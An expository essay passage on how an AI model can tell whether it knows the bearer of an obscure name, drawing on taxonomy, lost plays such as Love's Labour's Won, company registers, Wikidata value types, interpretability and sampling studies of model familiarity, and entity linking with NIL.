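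The Commission did this for *Allosaurus* in 2023, when *Opinion 2486 (Case 3506)* granted the request in *Allosaurus Marsh, 1877 (Dinosauria, Theropoda)* to replace a fragmentary type with a skull and skeleton from the same quarry. Varricchio and colleagues proposed bones from a Montana bonebed as a neotype for *Troodon*, and ICZN lists the request as Case 3917. A neotype would settle how the name *Troodon formosus* should be used in future, but not which kind of animal the original tooth came from. Historians have no equivalent procedure for reassigning a name such as Tolley & Marsh to a better-documented firm.

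### Names that no expert has placed

Species databases also need a status for names that nobody has studied yet. The Catalogue of Life, a global index of species, has a status called "Bare Name". One version of its glossary defines this as a name that is not yet placed, while in another version Catalogue of Life staff define it as a name without formal publication. These definitions differ because a properly published name may remain unplaced if no specialist has looked at it, and an unpublished name may belong to a well-studied animal.

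Botanists call a plant name "unplaced" when no expert has yet classified it as either the accepted name of a species or a synonym of another name. According to its documentation, the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh has to include such names in its list because the botanical code has no term for a name whose standing nobody has worked out, and because researchers can't investigate a name until it is in the database. A match in a list like this may therefore prove only that somebody entered the string. Without further evidence, the string could be a misprint, a program's misreading of a page, or even the name of a bacterium invented for a test.

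### Lost writings and *Love's Labour's Won*

Scholars of ancient literature separate what survives of a lost work from what other people wrote about it. Felix Jacoby's collection of lost Greek historians, which began to appear in 1923, numbers these separately as fragments and testimonia. A fragment transmits something the work contained, often in a later writer's paraphrase, while a testimonium is a report about the work or its author. Fragments can support claims about a work's content, though a paraphrase is weak evidence for its wording.

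*The Isle of Dogs*, a 1597 play by Thomas Nashe and Ben Jonson, is known only from reports. The authorities considered it seditious and jailed Jonson. Historians can therefore describe its reception in some detail, but nobody can reconstruct its plot from records of the scandal.

There is even less evidence for *Love's Labour's Won*. Francis Meres named six comedies by Shakespeare in *Palladis Tamia* (1598), and this is the only one that does not survive under the title he gave. For a long time scholars could suspect Meres had made a mistake. Then in 1953 the bookseller Solomon Pottesman found two leaves of an old account in the binding of a volume of sermons. T. W. Baldwin published them in 1957 and attributed them to Christopher Hunt, an Exeter bookseller. Hunt had listed "loves labor won" next to "loves labor lost" in August 1603.

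The two sources support some claims better than others. The title was in use by 1598, when Meres credited the work to Shakespeare and classed it as a comedy. Hunt probably had a printed copy, because other plays on his list were in print. No copy survives, but whole editions of Elizabethan plays could easily disappear. Only one copy of the first edition of *Titus Andronicus* is known, and it surfaced in Sweden in 1904. The popular idea that the play was a sequel has weaker support, since it rests on the paired titles and on the ending of *Love's Labour's Lost*, where the couples part for a year.

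The rival view is that the title belongs to a surviving play. *The Taming of the Shrew* is an obvious candidate because it is early and Meres left it out. Hunt's list also includes "taming of a shrew", which counts against this view, though Hunt may have meant *The Taming of a Shrew*, an anonymous play printed in 1594. Meres also left out *Much Ado About Nothing*, but it was in print under its own title from 1600, so Hunt had no obvious reason to use another. *All's Well That Ends Well* suits the title, but most scholars date it after 1598, and no edition is known before 1623.

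Identifying *Love's Labour's Won* with any of the surviving plays requires an extra assumption, such as an early version or a second title. A separate lost play requires only that an edition vanished, so it seems the more likely explanation, though it is still an inference. Before answering any question about the plot, an assistant should say that the title is attested twice and probably belonged to a lost play, and should mention that it may instead refer to a surviving one. Later uses of the title can also mislead a search. In 2014 the Royal Shakespeare Company staged *Much Ado About Nothing* as *Love's Labour's Won*, so some reviews now describe a cast and a complete story under that name.

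### Dissolved companies

A British company comes into existence when the registrar incorporates it and ceases to exist when it is dissolved. Companies House, the British register, usually holds a recently dissolved company's number, past names, dates of incorporation and dissolution, registered office, directors and filed accounts. Older files are less complete, and the National Archives keeps only a selection of them.

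The Companies House register was never meant to describe a company's business, so it may not show what the company sold, who its customers were, whether it traded or why it closed. The business may also be older than its date of incorporation, since a shop might open in 1920 and become a limited company in 1965. The registered office may be an accountant's address, and until March 2024 Companies House had little power to question what companies filed, so "The company reported a registered office in Leeds" is safer than "The company operated from Leeds".

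"Dissolved" is similarly narrow. A company may be dissolved because it failed, because its owners closed it, or because the registrar struck it off after it stopped filing documents. Under the Companies Act 2006, a dissolved company can return to the register, and the law then treats it as having existed throughout. Another company may have taken its name in the meantime, but the two have different company numbers.

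Tolley & Marsh was probably never on this register. The Companies Act 1862 required a trading partnership to register only if it had more than twenty members. An Act of 1916 created a separate register of business names, but it exempted firms that traded under the partners' own surnames. If Tolley and Marsh were the only partners, their firm could have traded for decades without appearing in either register. A missing record is evidence that a firm didn't exist only if the law required the firm to register.

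### Unknown value, no value and a blank field

Wikidata, the free database connected to Wikipedia, stores facts as statements about an item, each consisting of a property and a value. For a person, the property might be "spouse" and the value another person. Editors who cannot enter an ordinary value have two special marks. "Unknown value" means that a value exists but the statement does not identify it. "No value" means that there is none. If P(x, y) means that item x has the value y for some property, the possibilities are:

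- **Unknown value:** ∃y P(x, y), or "there is some y for which this holds".
- **No value:** ¬∃y P(x, y), or "there is no such y".
- **Blank field:** no statement either way.

*Beowulf* had an author whom nobody can identify, so "unknown value" suits its author field. "No value" suits Elizabeth I's spouse field because she never married. If the spouse field of a minor engineer is blank, the engineer may be single, married or widowed, and the answer may be in a newspaper that no editor has read. Treating the blank as "no value" relies on what database researchers call the closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the database is false. That works for a complete railway timetable but not for Wikidata. The mistake is easy to make in software, because the simplest kind of Wikidata query returns an empty result for both a blank field and "no value".

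An editor who accepted the directory as evidence of a real firm could give Tolley & Marsh a founding date of "unknown value" and add 1887 as the latest possible date, which records what the entry supports without inventing a year. But the editor would still be claiming that the firm was founded, which is false if the entry was a hoax. An editor who seriously doubts that the firm existed should therefore leave the field blank and describe the source instead. "Unknown value" also doesn't show how hard anyone looked for the date, so an assistant that finds it should not tell the user that the date is lost.

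The table sets out how far each label goes when there is no other evidence.

| Label | What an assistant may assert | What it may infer | What it must leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nomen nudum* | The name fails the code's conditions, in the view of whoever applied the label | The author probably had some animal in mind | How much is known about the animal, and whether a later author made the name available |
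| *Nomen dubium* | A named author doubts which species the name applies to | The type specimen is probably poor or hard to identify | Which species it belongs to, and whether other experts share the doubt |
| *Species inquirenda* | Someone considers the species' identity doubtful | Better specimens or further study may help | Whether it is a distinct species |
| Unplaced plant name | The name is in the list, and no expert has placed it there | It may be a synonym of a known species | Whether the name is validly published, and what plant it belongs to |
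| Fragment of a lost work | What the fragment contains, and who transmitted it | Something about the subject or style | The rest of the work |
| Report about a lost work | What the witness reported | That the work existed, if the witness is reliable | Any content that the report does not cover |
| Bare title | Who recorded the title, and when | A latest date, and perhaps a genre from the heading | The plot, and whether it is another title for a surviving work |
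| Dissolved company | The registered dates, number and filings | The kind of business, if the accounts or name indicate it | Whether it traded as described, and why it closed |
| "Unknown value" | The database records that a value exists without identifying it | Limits on the value, if an editor added them | The value itself, and whether another source has it |
| "No value" | The database records that there is no value | The field is not simply waiting for someone to fill it | Whether the editor was right, if the statement has no source |
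| Blank field | The database has no statement on the point | Nothing about the bearer | Whether a value exists, and whether anyone knows it |

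## Finding out whether the model knows the bearer

A label such as "unplaced" or "unknown value" helps an assistant only after it has found the record. Before any search, the assistant has only the user's message and its weights, and its next step depends on whether those weights contain any information about the bearer. A developer can check this by asking the model, by comparing several sampled answers to the same question, or by reading the network's internal activity as it processes the name. Users can also use the first two methods, but the third requires access to the weights.

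Asking the model for facts tests whether it recognizes the bearer, whereas its internal activity mostly shows whether the name is familiar. Recognition and familiarity usually go together for famous names, but a name that is often repeated without information about its bearer can be familiar even if the model doesn't recognize the bearer.

### Asking for facts

The most informative way to ask is to request facts and then check them. Li and Shi measured recognition in this way and called the resulting score NameRank. Their prompt gave a name and a short description, asked for about 150 words on what the model knew, and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. The description covered a person's role, employer and field, but never their works or any dates. Each of 36 models answered from its weights alone. A separate model, the judge, compared every answer with a reference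 text and gave it 1 if it met the recognition standard and 0 if it did not. The score for a name e is the share of models that earned a 1:

NameRank(e) = (1/36) × Σ rec(m, e)

Here rec(m, e) is the judge's verdict on model m, and the sum runs over all 36 models. A score of 0.12 means about four of them recognised the name.

The judge may reject a claim using anything it knows, but it may accept one only if the reference text or its own reliable knowledge confirms it. For people about whom a judge is unlikely to have reliable knowledge, such as competition medallists, only facts in the reference text and major, widely documented achievements count. Without these rules, a judge could reward any detail that sounded right. A common automatic alternative, which scores how similar an answer is in meaning to the reference text, easily makes this mistake because an invented biography of a computer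 scientist looks much like a real one. Li and Shi found that answers that showed recognition averaged 0.88 on this score and answers that did not averaged 0.80, with heavy overlap.

To find out how much guessing could still score, Li and Shi put 45 fictional names through the same process. Fictional people and products scored 0.02 or less. Fictional papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title reveals the topic and lets a model guess plausibly. Bare names can reveal information in the same way. If the user's question mentions that Tolley & Marsh were rope-makers, an answer that they supplied rope to ships is not evidence that the model recognizes the name.

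The engineers on the GPT-5 system card have a low score, 0.09, which depends partly on which model judges the answers. Li and Shi had three models judge the same sample. Gemini and Claude each judged that 7% of the answers about the engineers showed recognition, and GPT-5.1 judged that none did. All three ranked the engineers lowest and well-known machine-learning methods highest, so the engineers' low rank is more reliable than their exact score.

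Being named in a published list seems to do little to help models recognise a person, which may be why the score is so low. OpenAI published the system card in August 2025, so models whose training text ended earlier cannot have read it. Those models recognised the engineers 5% of the time, and models with later training text recognised them 4% of the time. For the people listed as authors on a technical report for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, recognition rose from 1% in models whose training text ended before the report appeared to 12% in later ones. But recognition of established researchers and other comparison groups rose by 35 percentage points between the same two sets of models, because newer models recall more and answer more readily.

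That is what one would expect if the list contains only names. All 80 engineers came with the same description of their role, and the judge gives no credit for repeating it. A model that had memorised the whole list and nothing else would therefore score zero, as would a model that had never seen any of the names. NameRank can show that a model has no further facts to offer, but not whether it has seen the name.

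One answer from one model is also weaker evidence than an average over 36. When Li and Shi reworded their prompt, the verdict for a given model and name stayed the same in 90–91% of cases. Most changes involved names near the boundary between recognised and unrecognised, where a slightly different instruction can make a model reply "unknown".

### Asking the model whether it knows

It would take less work to ask the model whether it knows the name than to test it on facts. Li and Shi tried this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They drew 3,350 pairs from 400 real and 30 fictional names and asked each model which of the two it knew more specific facts about. The model could also reply that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. They used these choices to compute a ranking of the names for each model, much as chess ratings are computed from games.

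Each ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the 36 models recognised the names, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. But among the names a model demonstrably knew, its ranking had almost no relation to its own earlier answers, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04. The rankings from the three companies' models correlated with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that when a model is asked what it knows, its answer reflects how famous the name is rather than what the model itself knows.

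The near-zero correlation applies only to how a model ranks names it already knows. Knowledge of each bearer was measured by how much of a reference text a single answer covered. Li and Shi point out that these scores are a poor measure of how deeply a model knows each bearer, because some reference texts are easier to cover than others. The low correlation may be partly due to this flaw in the measure.

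For bare names, the more relevant comparisons paired a name the model knew with one it didn't. The models chose the known name in 63–74% of these pairs and the unknown one in 9–14%. In the rest they mostly declined to choose, so when these models err, they tend to claim too little knowledge. In 684 pairings of a fictional name with a known one, they chose the fictional name once. Even when the unknown name was the more famous of the two, they claimed to know it better in at most 9% of cases, though there were few such pairs.

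An earlier experiment was less reassuring. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, whether it was sure that it knew a particular player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "Yes" even when it had failed to give a single correct fact about the entity. The contrast could be because Gemma 2 is much weaker than the 2026 models, or because it had to answer yes or no without a second name for comparison.

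A model's statement that it knows a firm could also be invented, just like a founding date. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from a made-up report. The researchers therefore planted the internal pattern for a known concept in a model's activity and asked the model about its own state. In some conditions, models detected the planted concept and named it correctly. Some self-reports therefore depend on internal states, but a user can't tell which ones, so "Yes, I know Tolley & Marsh" is weak evidence of knowledge until the model adds a specific fact.

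### Directions for known and unknown names

After each layer, the network represents each token of the text as a vector. Researchers often find that a direction in the space of these vectors corresponds to a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to knowing or not knowing a name's bearer.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 for facts recorded there. If the model got at least two facts right, they counted the thing as known. If it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown, and they discarded the cases in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they calculated a separation score:

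score = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

The researchers scored each direction by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown ones. A direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find "unknown" directions, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted a direction that worked for every kind of thing, so they chose the one whose lowest score in any category was highest. The chosen "known" direction is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" one is active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "20 Angry Men". The clearest directions appeared in the middle layers.

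A direction could go along with ignorance without having any effect on the answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction d to the vector x while the model is running:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets how strongly a direction is added. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the same direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

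The directions also affect recall. Certain parts of the network, called attention heads, normally carry facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. They attend less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduces their attention to known names too. A rarely mentioned name might therefore trigger the "unknown" direction and keep the model from recalling a fact that its weights contain.

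The default refusal circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku works in a similar way. The researchers could make the model invent an answer about Michael Batkin either by activating the features for known names or by suppressing those for unknown names, which suggests that both affect whether the model answers.

In one misfire that researchers had not induced, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. Some of the features that switch off the circuit for famous names, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, were weakly active for Karpathy's name. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name is far from a bare name, since the model had plenty of information about him, but it lacked the fact it needed to answer the question. The circuit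 apparently responded to the familiarity of the name, which is a poor guide to whether the model can answer a particular question. A familiar bare name is an extreme case, because the model lacks all such facts about its bearer.

Tracing a circuit is too slow to use on every question. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. A single direction takes much less work to read once somebody has found it.

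Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found such a direction with a simpler method. They took ordinary questions and replaced the real name in each with a fictional one of the same type, so that "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" might become "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" They averaged the activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight Chinese model, over 64 questions of each kind. Subtracting the real-name average from the fictional-name average gave a direction that points from real names towards fictional ones. Because the paired questions differ only in the name, little else can account for the difference in activity. Directions computed from unmatched sets of questions had smaller effects.

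Adding this direction in the middle layers made Qwen3-4B abstain more often about fictional things, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. But adding it also made the model abstain on some questions it should have answered about real things. Adding the direction therefore makes the model more cautious but no better at telling fictional things from real ones.

Itai and colleagues computed similar directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. Steering with any one of them also changed how often the model abstained for the other reasons, so the directions appear to share a component. This makes refusals hard to interpret. A model that declines to identify someone on a contributor list may lack the information, may be responding to an ambiguous name, or may be treating the question as an invasion of privacy.

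### Famous, obscure and fabricated names in Bielik

Most of these experiments compare famous names with unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether a model's activity distinguishes a real but obscure bearer from no bearer at all. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated the two cases in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights.

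The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The obscure ones were real people from lower leagues, whom the models almost certainly could not describe. The fabricated names were well-formed Polish names like "Roman Lewandowicz", roughly matched in length to the famous ones. Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was or what the place was.

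Brzezinka recorded the activity of the network's neurons just before the model began its answer. The reading came from the last token of the prompt and not the last token of the name, because a rare string of letters can disturb the activity at its own position whatever the model knows. The starting hypothesis was that recall produces concentrated activity in a few neurons, while invention spreads activity over many. If neuron i in a given layer has activity a_i, its share of the total is

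p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²

and two numbers summarise how concentrated the shares are:

IPR = Σ p_i²

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, a measure borrowed from physics, and S is the entropy of the shares. If a layer had only four neurons and they were equally active, each share would be 0.25 and the IPR would be 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one of them had all the activity, the IPR would be 1. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is four in the first example and one in the second. Entropy, by contrast, is highest when the activity is evenly spread. Before calculating either measure, Brzezinka capped the most extreme activities because a few neurons with huge values could otherwise dominate the result.

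Researchers often use a measure called AUROC to judge how well a number separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. A value of 0.5 means the number does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. The better of the two concentration measures had an AUROC of 0.95–1.00 for separating famous from fabricated names in every category and every model. A classifier that Brzezinka trained on labelled examples reached 0.99–1.00.

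Some of this success could come from searching through dozens of layers for the best one. To check, Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels 10,000 times and repeated the search each time. Only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded about 0.70–0.72, and none reached the real result. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half, the average was still 0.93–0.97. The cap on extreme activities helped somewhat, since other settings lowered the smallest model's best entropy score from 0.94 to between 0.89 and 0.91. The study also counts separation in either direction, so the scores show that the groups differ but alone don't confirm that famous names produce the more concentrated activity.

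The results for obscure real athletes show that the strangeness of invented names cannot explain the main result. The measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at 0.97–1.00, at least as well as they separated famous athletes from fabricated ones. Separating obscure athletes from fabricated ones was much harder, at 0.70–0.82. Shuffled labels sometimes scored at least as high as 0.70 in the main comparison, which had the same number of names.

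The trained classifier did better on obscure and fabricated athletes, scoring 0.82–0.91. Brzezinka attributes the difference mainly to leftover peculiarities of the invented names, but allows that the models may be slightly familiar with some real ones. The first explanation is a serious problem for any practical use of the classifier to detect whether a bearer exists. A classifier trained on names invented for one study can learn how those names were put together, and there would be no reason to expect it to work on a printer's error or a hoax from 1887.

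Brzezinka describes the signal as reading "familiarity, not existence". Ferrando and colleagues' results fit this, since their "unknown" entities came from Wikidata and most were presumably real. Tolley & Marsh would probably look much like a newly invented firm. By the same reasoning, "Sherlock Holmes" should look familiar although the name has no bearer. An unfamiliar reading is a good reason to search, but it doesn't justify telling the user that the firm never existed.

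A reading that marks a name as familiar also doesn't show that the answer will be right. Brzezinka collected five answers about each athlete from each model and had another model check those about the famous ones. The smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. A more lenient check, which allowed omissions and cut-off sentences, raised these numbers to 6 and 33. The models often identified the person correctly and then added an achievement that never happened, such as a world championship for Lewandowski. Concentration barely helped predict which famous athletes the models would make such errors about. It separated them from the rest with a score of only 0.68–0.78 in the comparisons with enough cases, about what a search through many layers might produce by chance.

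The models' familiarity signal rarely led them to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or fabricated people, two were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was a hedge. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, so Brzezinka gave the same prompts to two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The smaller version had no athlete for whom all five answers were refusals. The larger, with 12 billion weights, refused in all five answers for 28 obscure athletes, 24 fabricated ones and 7 famous ones, out of 42 athletes in each group.

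This contrast shows that the prompt did not prevent abstention and that a model of roughly Bielik's size can learn to abstain selectively. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models after the initial training on text prediction. The larger Gemma refused to answer about slightly more real people than fabricated ones, so a refusal is poor evidence about whether someone exists. Gemma's familiarity signal was weaker for the several athletes who were famous only in Poland, as expected if the signal depends on what a particular model has learned.

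A classifier trained on people may not work on firms, plays or species, which may need tests of their own. Brzezinka found that a classifier trained on one group of people, such as athletes, worked almost perfectly on another, such as musicians. But one trained on cities scored as low as 0.64 on athletes, partly because the prompts asked "what" about cities and "who" about people. When the wording was the same for both, a classifier trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities, while one trained on cities scored only between 0.82 and 0.98 on writers.

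### Sampling several answers

Sampling needs no access to the model's internals. If you ask a model five times when Tolley & Marsh was founded, with some randomness in its choice of words, it may give five different years. A model that has learned the date should usually repeat it.

Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. Another model groups the answers by meaning, so that "a footballer" and "he plays football" count as one. If q_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

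H = −Σ q_k ln q_k

The entropy of five answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 5, or about 1.61, when they all differ. If three answers call a man a footballer, one a swimmer and one a cyclist, the entropy is about 0.95.

Brzezinka applied this to the five answers about each athlete, so the results can be compared directly with internal activity. The figures below are AUROC values for the four Bielik models.

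| Athletes compared | Concentration of activity | Trained classifier | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and fabricated | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83–0.93 |
| Obscure and fabricated | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | Not given |

Reading the model's activity shows more clearly whether it knows the bearer, and takes only one pass through the prompt. Semantic entropy usually uses ten or more samples, so its figures from five could probably improve with more.

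Brzezinka argues that sampling is better at identifying wrong answers, where it scored 0.78–0.87. But that score covers all 126 athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or fabricated, so a method could score well just by detecting which people were unfamiliar. The weak result for concentration covers only the 42 famous athletes. The methods do use different information, since concentration measures the response to the prompt and sampling measures how much the answers vary, but these figures don't show how much better sampling would do than concentration on famous names alone.

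Agreement between samples can also mislead. In all four models, answers about fabricated athletes agreed with one another more than answers about obscure real ones did. In the largest model, the average semantic entropy was 0.97 for fabricated names and 1.29 for obscure real ones. One possible reason is that an invented name suggests a stock answer, such as "a Polish footballer", which the model then repeats. The question can also suggest an answer. If the user has mentioned the directory's heading, five answers will probably agree that Tolley & Marsh made rope, even though the model has recalled nothing.

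The checks are more useful together. Brzezinka suggests measuring how concentrated the model's activity is while it processes the prompt, which takes almost no extra compute, and sending unfamiliar names to a search. If the name is familiar, the assistant should still produce a specific fact that wasn't in the question, and repeated samples should agree on it. A name that has been copied widely without any facts about its bearer would pass the familiarity check, but the model probably wouldn't give the same founding date in five samples.

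### When the model draws a blank

The model's weights may hold something about the bearer even when the model states no specific fact, its answers disagree with each other and the name looks unfamiliar. In a test by Calderon and colleagues, many of the Wikipedia facts that models failed to recall were still stored in their weights.

The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in more than half of its attempts, in either of two versions of a task, after reading the passage that leads up to it in Wikipedia. To count the fact as known, they required the model to answer four questions without the passage, each correctly more than half of the time. Two questions asked about the fact in the order in which Wikipedia presents it, and two reversed that order. For example, a model may say correctly that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to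 name the band that played its first show there. Part of the gap between stored and known facts comes from these definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as stored and four to count as known. Even so, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed on 11–12% of all the facts after reasoning step by step.

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed Wikipedia's order, and 74% when the question reversed that order. When they offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the models. The connection seems to be stored in both directions, but the model has trouble producing the name without a cue.

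Rarity affects recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 85% of the stored facts about popular subjects but only 63% of those about rare ones. When a user asks by name about someone whose page few people read, the model is therefore more likely to fail to recall facts it has stored.

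A model's failure to answer "Who was Christopher Hunt?" is thus a reason to ask about him in a different way. The model might produce his name when asked which Exeter bookseller listed *Love's Labour's Won* in 1603. The extra detail may help it recall a stored fact, but it also makes guessing easier. If the question offers four possible answers, a model guessing at random has a one in four chance of being right.

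Reasoning before answering helps mainly when the model has stored the fact. With reasoning, models built for it correctly answered 40–65% of questions about facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% for facts they had apparently not stored. Some of the correct answers in the second group may be guesses or inferences from related facts.

A model may give no information about the bearer for several reasons. It may have learned the fact but fail to recall it. It may have processed a page about the bearer during training without retaining anything specific, or the page may not have been in its training text. The only source may be a directory that nobody has digitised. None of these checks can distinguish a bearer listed only in an undigitised directory from one with no record at all.

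## Looking the name up and matching it to a record

An assistant that recalls nothing about a name can search for it. The search may return a record of something with the same or a similar name, so the assistant has to decide whether the record is about the thing the user asked about. If the search returns nothing, the source may be incomplete. Even a page that uses the right name may be repeating a mistake or a hoax.

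### Entity linking and NIL

Researchers call the matching task entity linking. *Neural Entity Linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding a mention in a text and connecting it to an entry in a knowledge base, such as Wikidata. In the paper's example, a report on a football match mentions Scott Young. The name could belong to a Welsh footballer, an American football player or a writer, and the linker should choose the Welshman.

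Most linkers start by making a shortlist of candidate entries. A neural network turns the mention and the words around it into a vector, and does the same for each candidate's description. The linker then ranks the candidates by how similar their vectors are to the mention's. If M is the set of mentions, C their contexts and E the entries, the basic task is a function

(M, C) → E

which has to choose an entry every time. It will therefore get every name without an entry wrong. The extended task adds NIL, the label for a name that matches no entry:

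(M, C) → E ∪ {NIL}

Sevgili and colleagues describe four common ways to decide when the answer is NIL:

- **No candidates.** The shortlist is empty, so the linker returns NIL.
- **A threshold.** The linker returns NIL if even the best candidate scores below a fixed value.
- **A NIL candidate.** NIL competes with the real entries in the ranking and sometimes wins.
- **A separate classifier.** After the ranking, a second program accepts or rejects the best match, using its score and other clues.

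Whether the shortlist is empty depends heavily on how the linker searches. "Big Blue" is a nickname for IBM, but when Sevgili and colleagues searched for it in Wikipedia titles, a random sample of the matches included a trail and a cave crayfish but not IBM. A list of aliases fixes this. Another method counts how often a name links to each Wikipedia page, which favours well-known entities. A firm without a page has no links, so this method can never shortlist it.

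The threshold is easiest to understand with numbers. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Not Link*, give each candidate one score for how well its description fits the context and another for whether it is the right type of thing. The combined score is

s = λ × (text score) + (1 − λ) × (type score)

where λ sets the weight of the text. The linker takes the highest-scoring candidate if it reaches 0.5, and otherwise returns NIL. Suppose it has to match the directory's "Tolley & Marsh, rope-makers" with λ = 0.8, and the database has no entry for the firm:

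| Candidate | Text score | Type score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolley Marsh, a nature reserve | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Marsh & Co., ship's chandlers | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Tolley & Sons, rope-makers founded in 1903 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The linker would have chosen the nature reserve on the text score alone. Adding the type score rules out the reserve but lifts Tolley & Sons above the threshold, even though a firm founded in 1903 can't appear in a directory of 1887. A threshold of 0.6 would give the right answer here, but it would also reject every correct match that scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Checking the dates would be better, because a similarity score can stay high even when a contradiction makes the match impossible.

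Some linkers convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one across the shortlist, which makes a threshold less useful. If Tolley & Sons were the only candidate, its probability would be 1 however badly it fitted.

Zhu and colleagues used AIDA, a standard collection of news articles, to measure how mentions without entries affect accuracy. BLINK, a widely used linker, correctly linked 87% of mentions when all of them had entries. When the test included mentions without entries, its overall accuracy fell to 80%, and it correctly returned NIL for only 45% of the mentions without entries. Adding type scores raised the 45% to 59%. Zhu and colleagues also checked 300 of the mentions that AIDA labels NIL and found that about 10% did have a matching entry, so some of BLINK's apparent errors were probably correct. Even so, BLINK often linked a name to the wrong entry when the right one was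 missing.

### What NIL leaves open

A name can lack an entry because the database is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues call this a missing entity. Their example is the byline "Peter Blackburn" on a news report from 1996. Wikipedia had entries for a bishop, a politician and a badminton player of that name, but none for the journalist.

They contrast this with a non-entity phrase, which looks like a name but does not stand for any particular thing. "The Householder" is the title of a novel and a film, but in a sentence about the stages of Hindu life, "the householder" means anyone at that stage. In Zhu and colleagues' dataset, 83% of the NIL cases were phrases like this. In their AIDA sample, 73% were missing entities and 10% were phrases. Linkers learned to predict NIL better when their training data included both kinds.

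An assistant should look elsewhere for Peter Blackburn, but not for "the householder", who is nobody in particular. A hoax is a third case, because "Tolley & Marsh" would work as a firm's name in the directory even if the publisher had invented the firm. A linker returns NIL in all three cases, so NIL means only that the database has no matching record and doesn't show whether the name refers to anything.

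Several unmatched mentions may also refer to the same thing. Heist and Paulheim (2023), in *NASTyLinker*, found four different things called James Lake in Wikipedia's lists: a lake in Ontario, a lake in Montana, a musician and a character in a soap opera. Only the Ontario lake had its own page. A linker that labels the other three NIL avoids linking them to the wrong page but doesn't record that they are three different things.

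Heist and Paulheim's program therefore groups mentions as well as matching them to entries. It assigns a similarity between 0 and 1 to every pair of mentions and to every pairing of a mention with an entry. A mention can connect to an entry through other mentions, in which case the program multiplies the similarities along the path. Suppose mention A matches an entry at 0.9, mention B resembles A at 0.8, and mention C resembles B at 0.9. B's connection to the entry is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and C's is 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648. With a threshold of 0.75, the program matches only A to the entry. B and C form a separate group, which represents something the database lacks.

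This can also override a direct match. In another of their examples, a mention matches one entry directly at 0.80 but reaches a different entry through a similar mention at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the program chooses the second entry. Heist and Paulheim defend this by arguing that the contexts of two mentions of the same thing are usually more alike than a mention's context and a database description.

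The program linked known things in Wikipedia's lists with up to 87% accuracy and identified missing ones with up to 90%. Bare names would probably be harder, because much of the program's evidence comes from the surrounding text, and two lists of contributors that both include "Wei Zhang" may provide almost none. Grouping the two mentions would then mean assuming that people with the same name are the same person. It is safer to keep the mentions separate unless the lists share an employer, a project or some other detail.

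### Attraction to a better-known namesake

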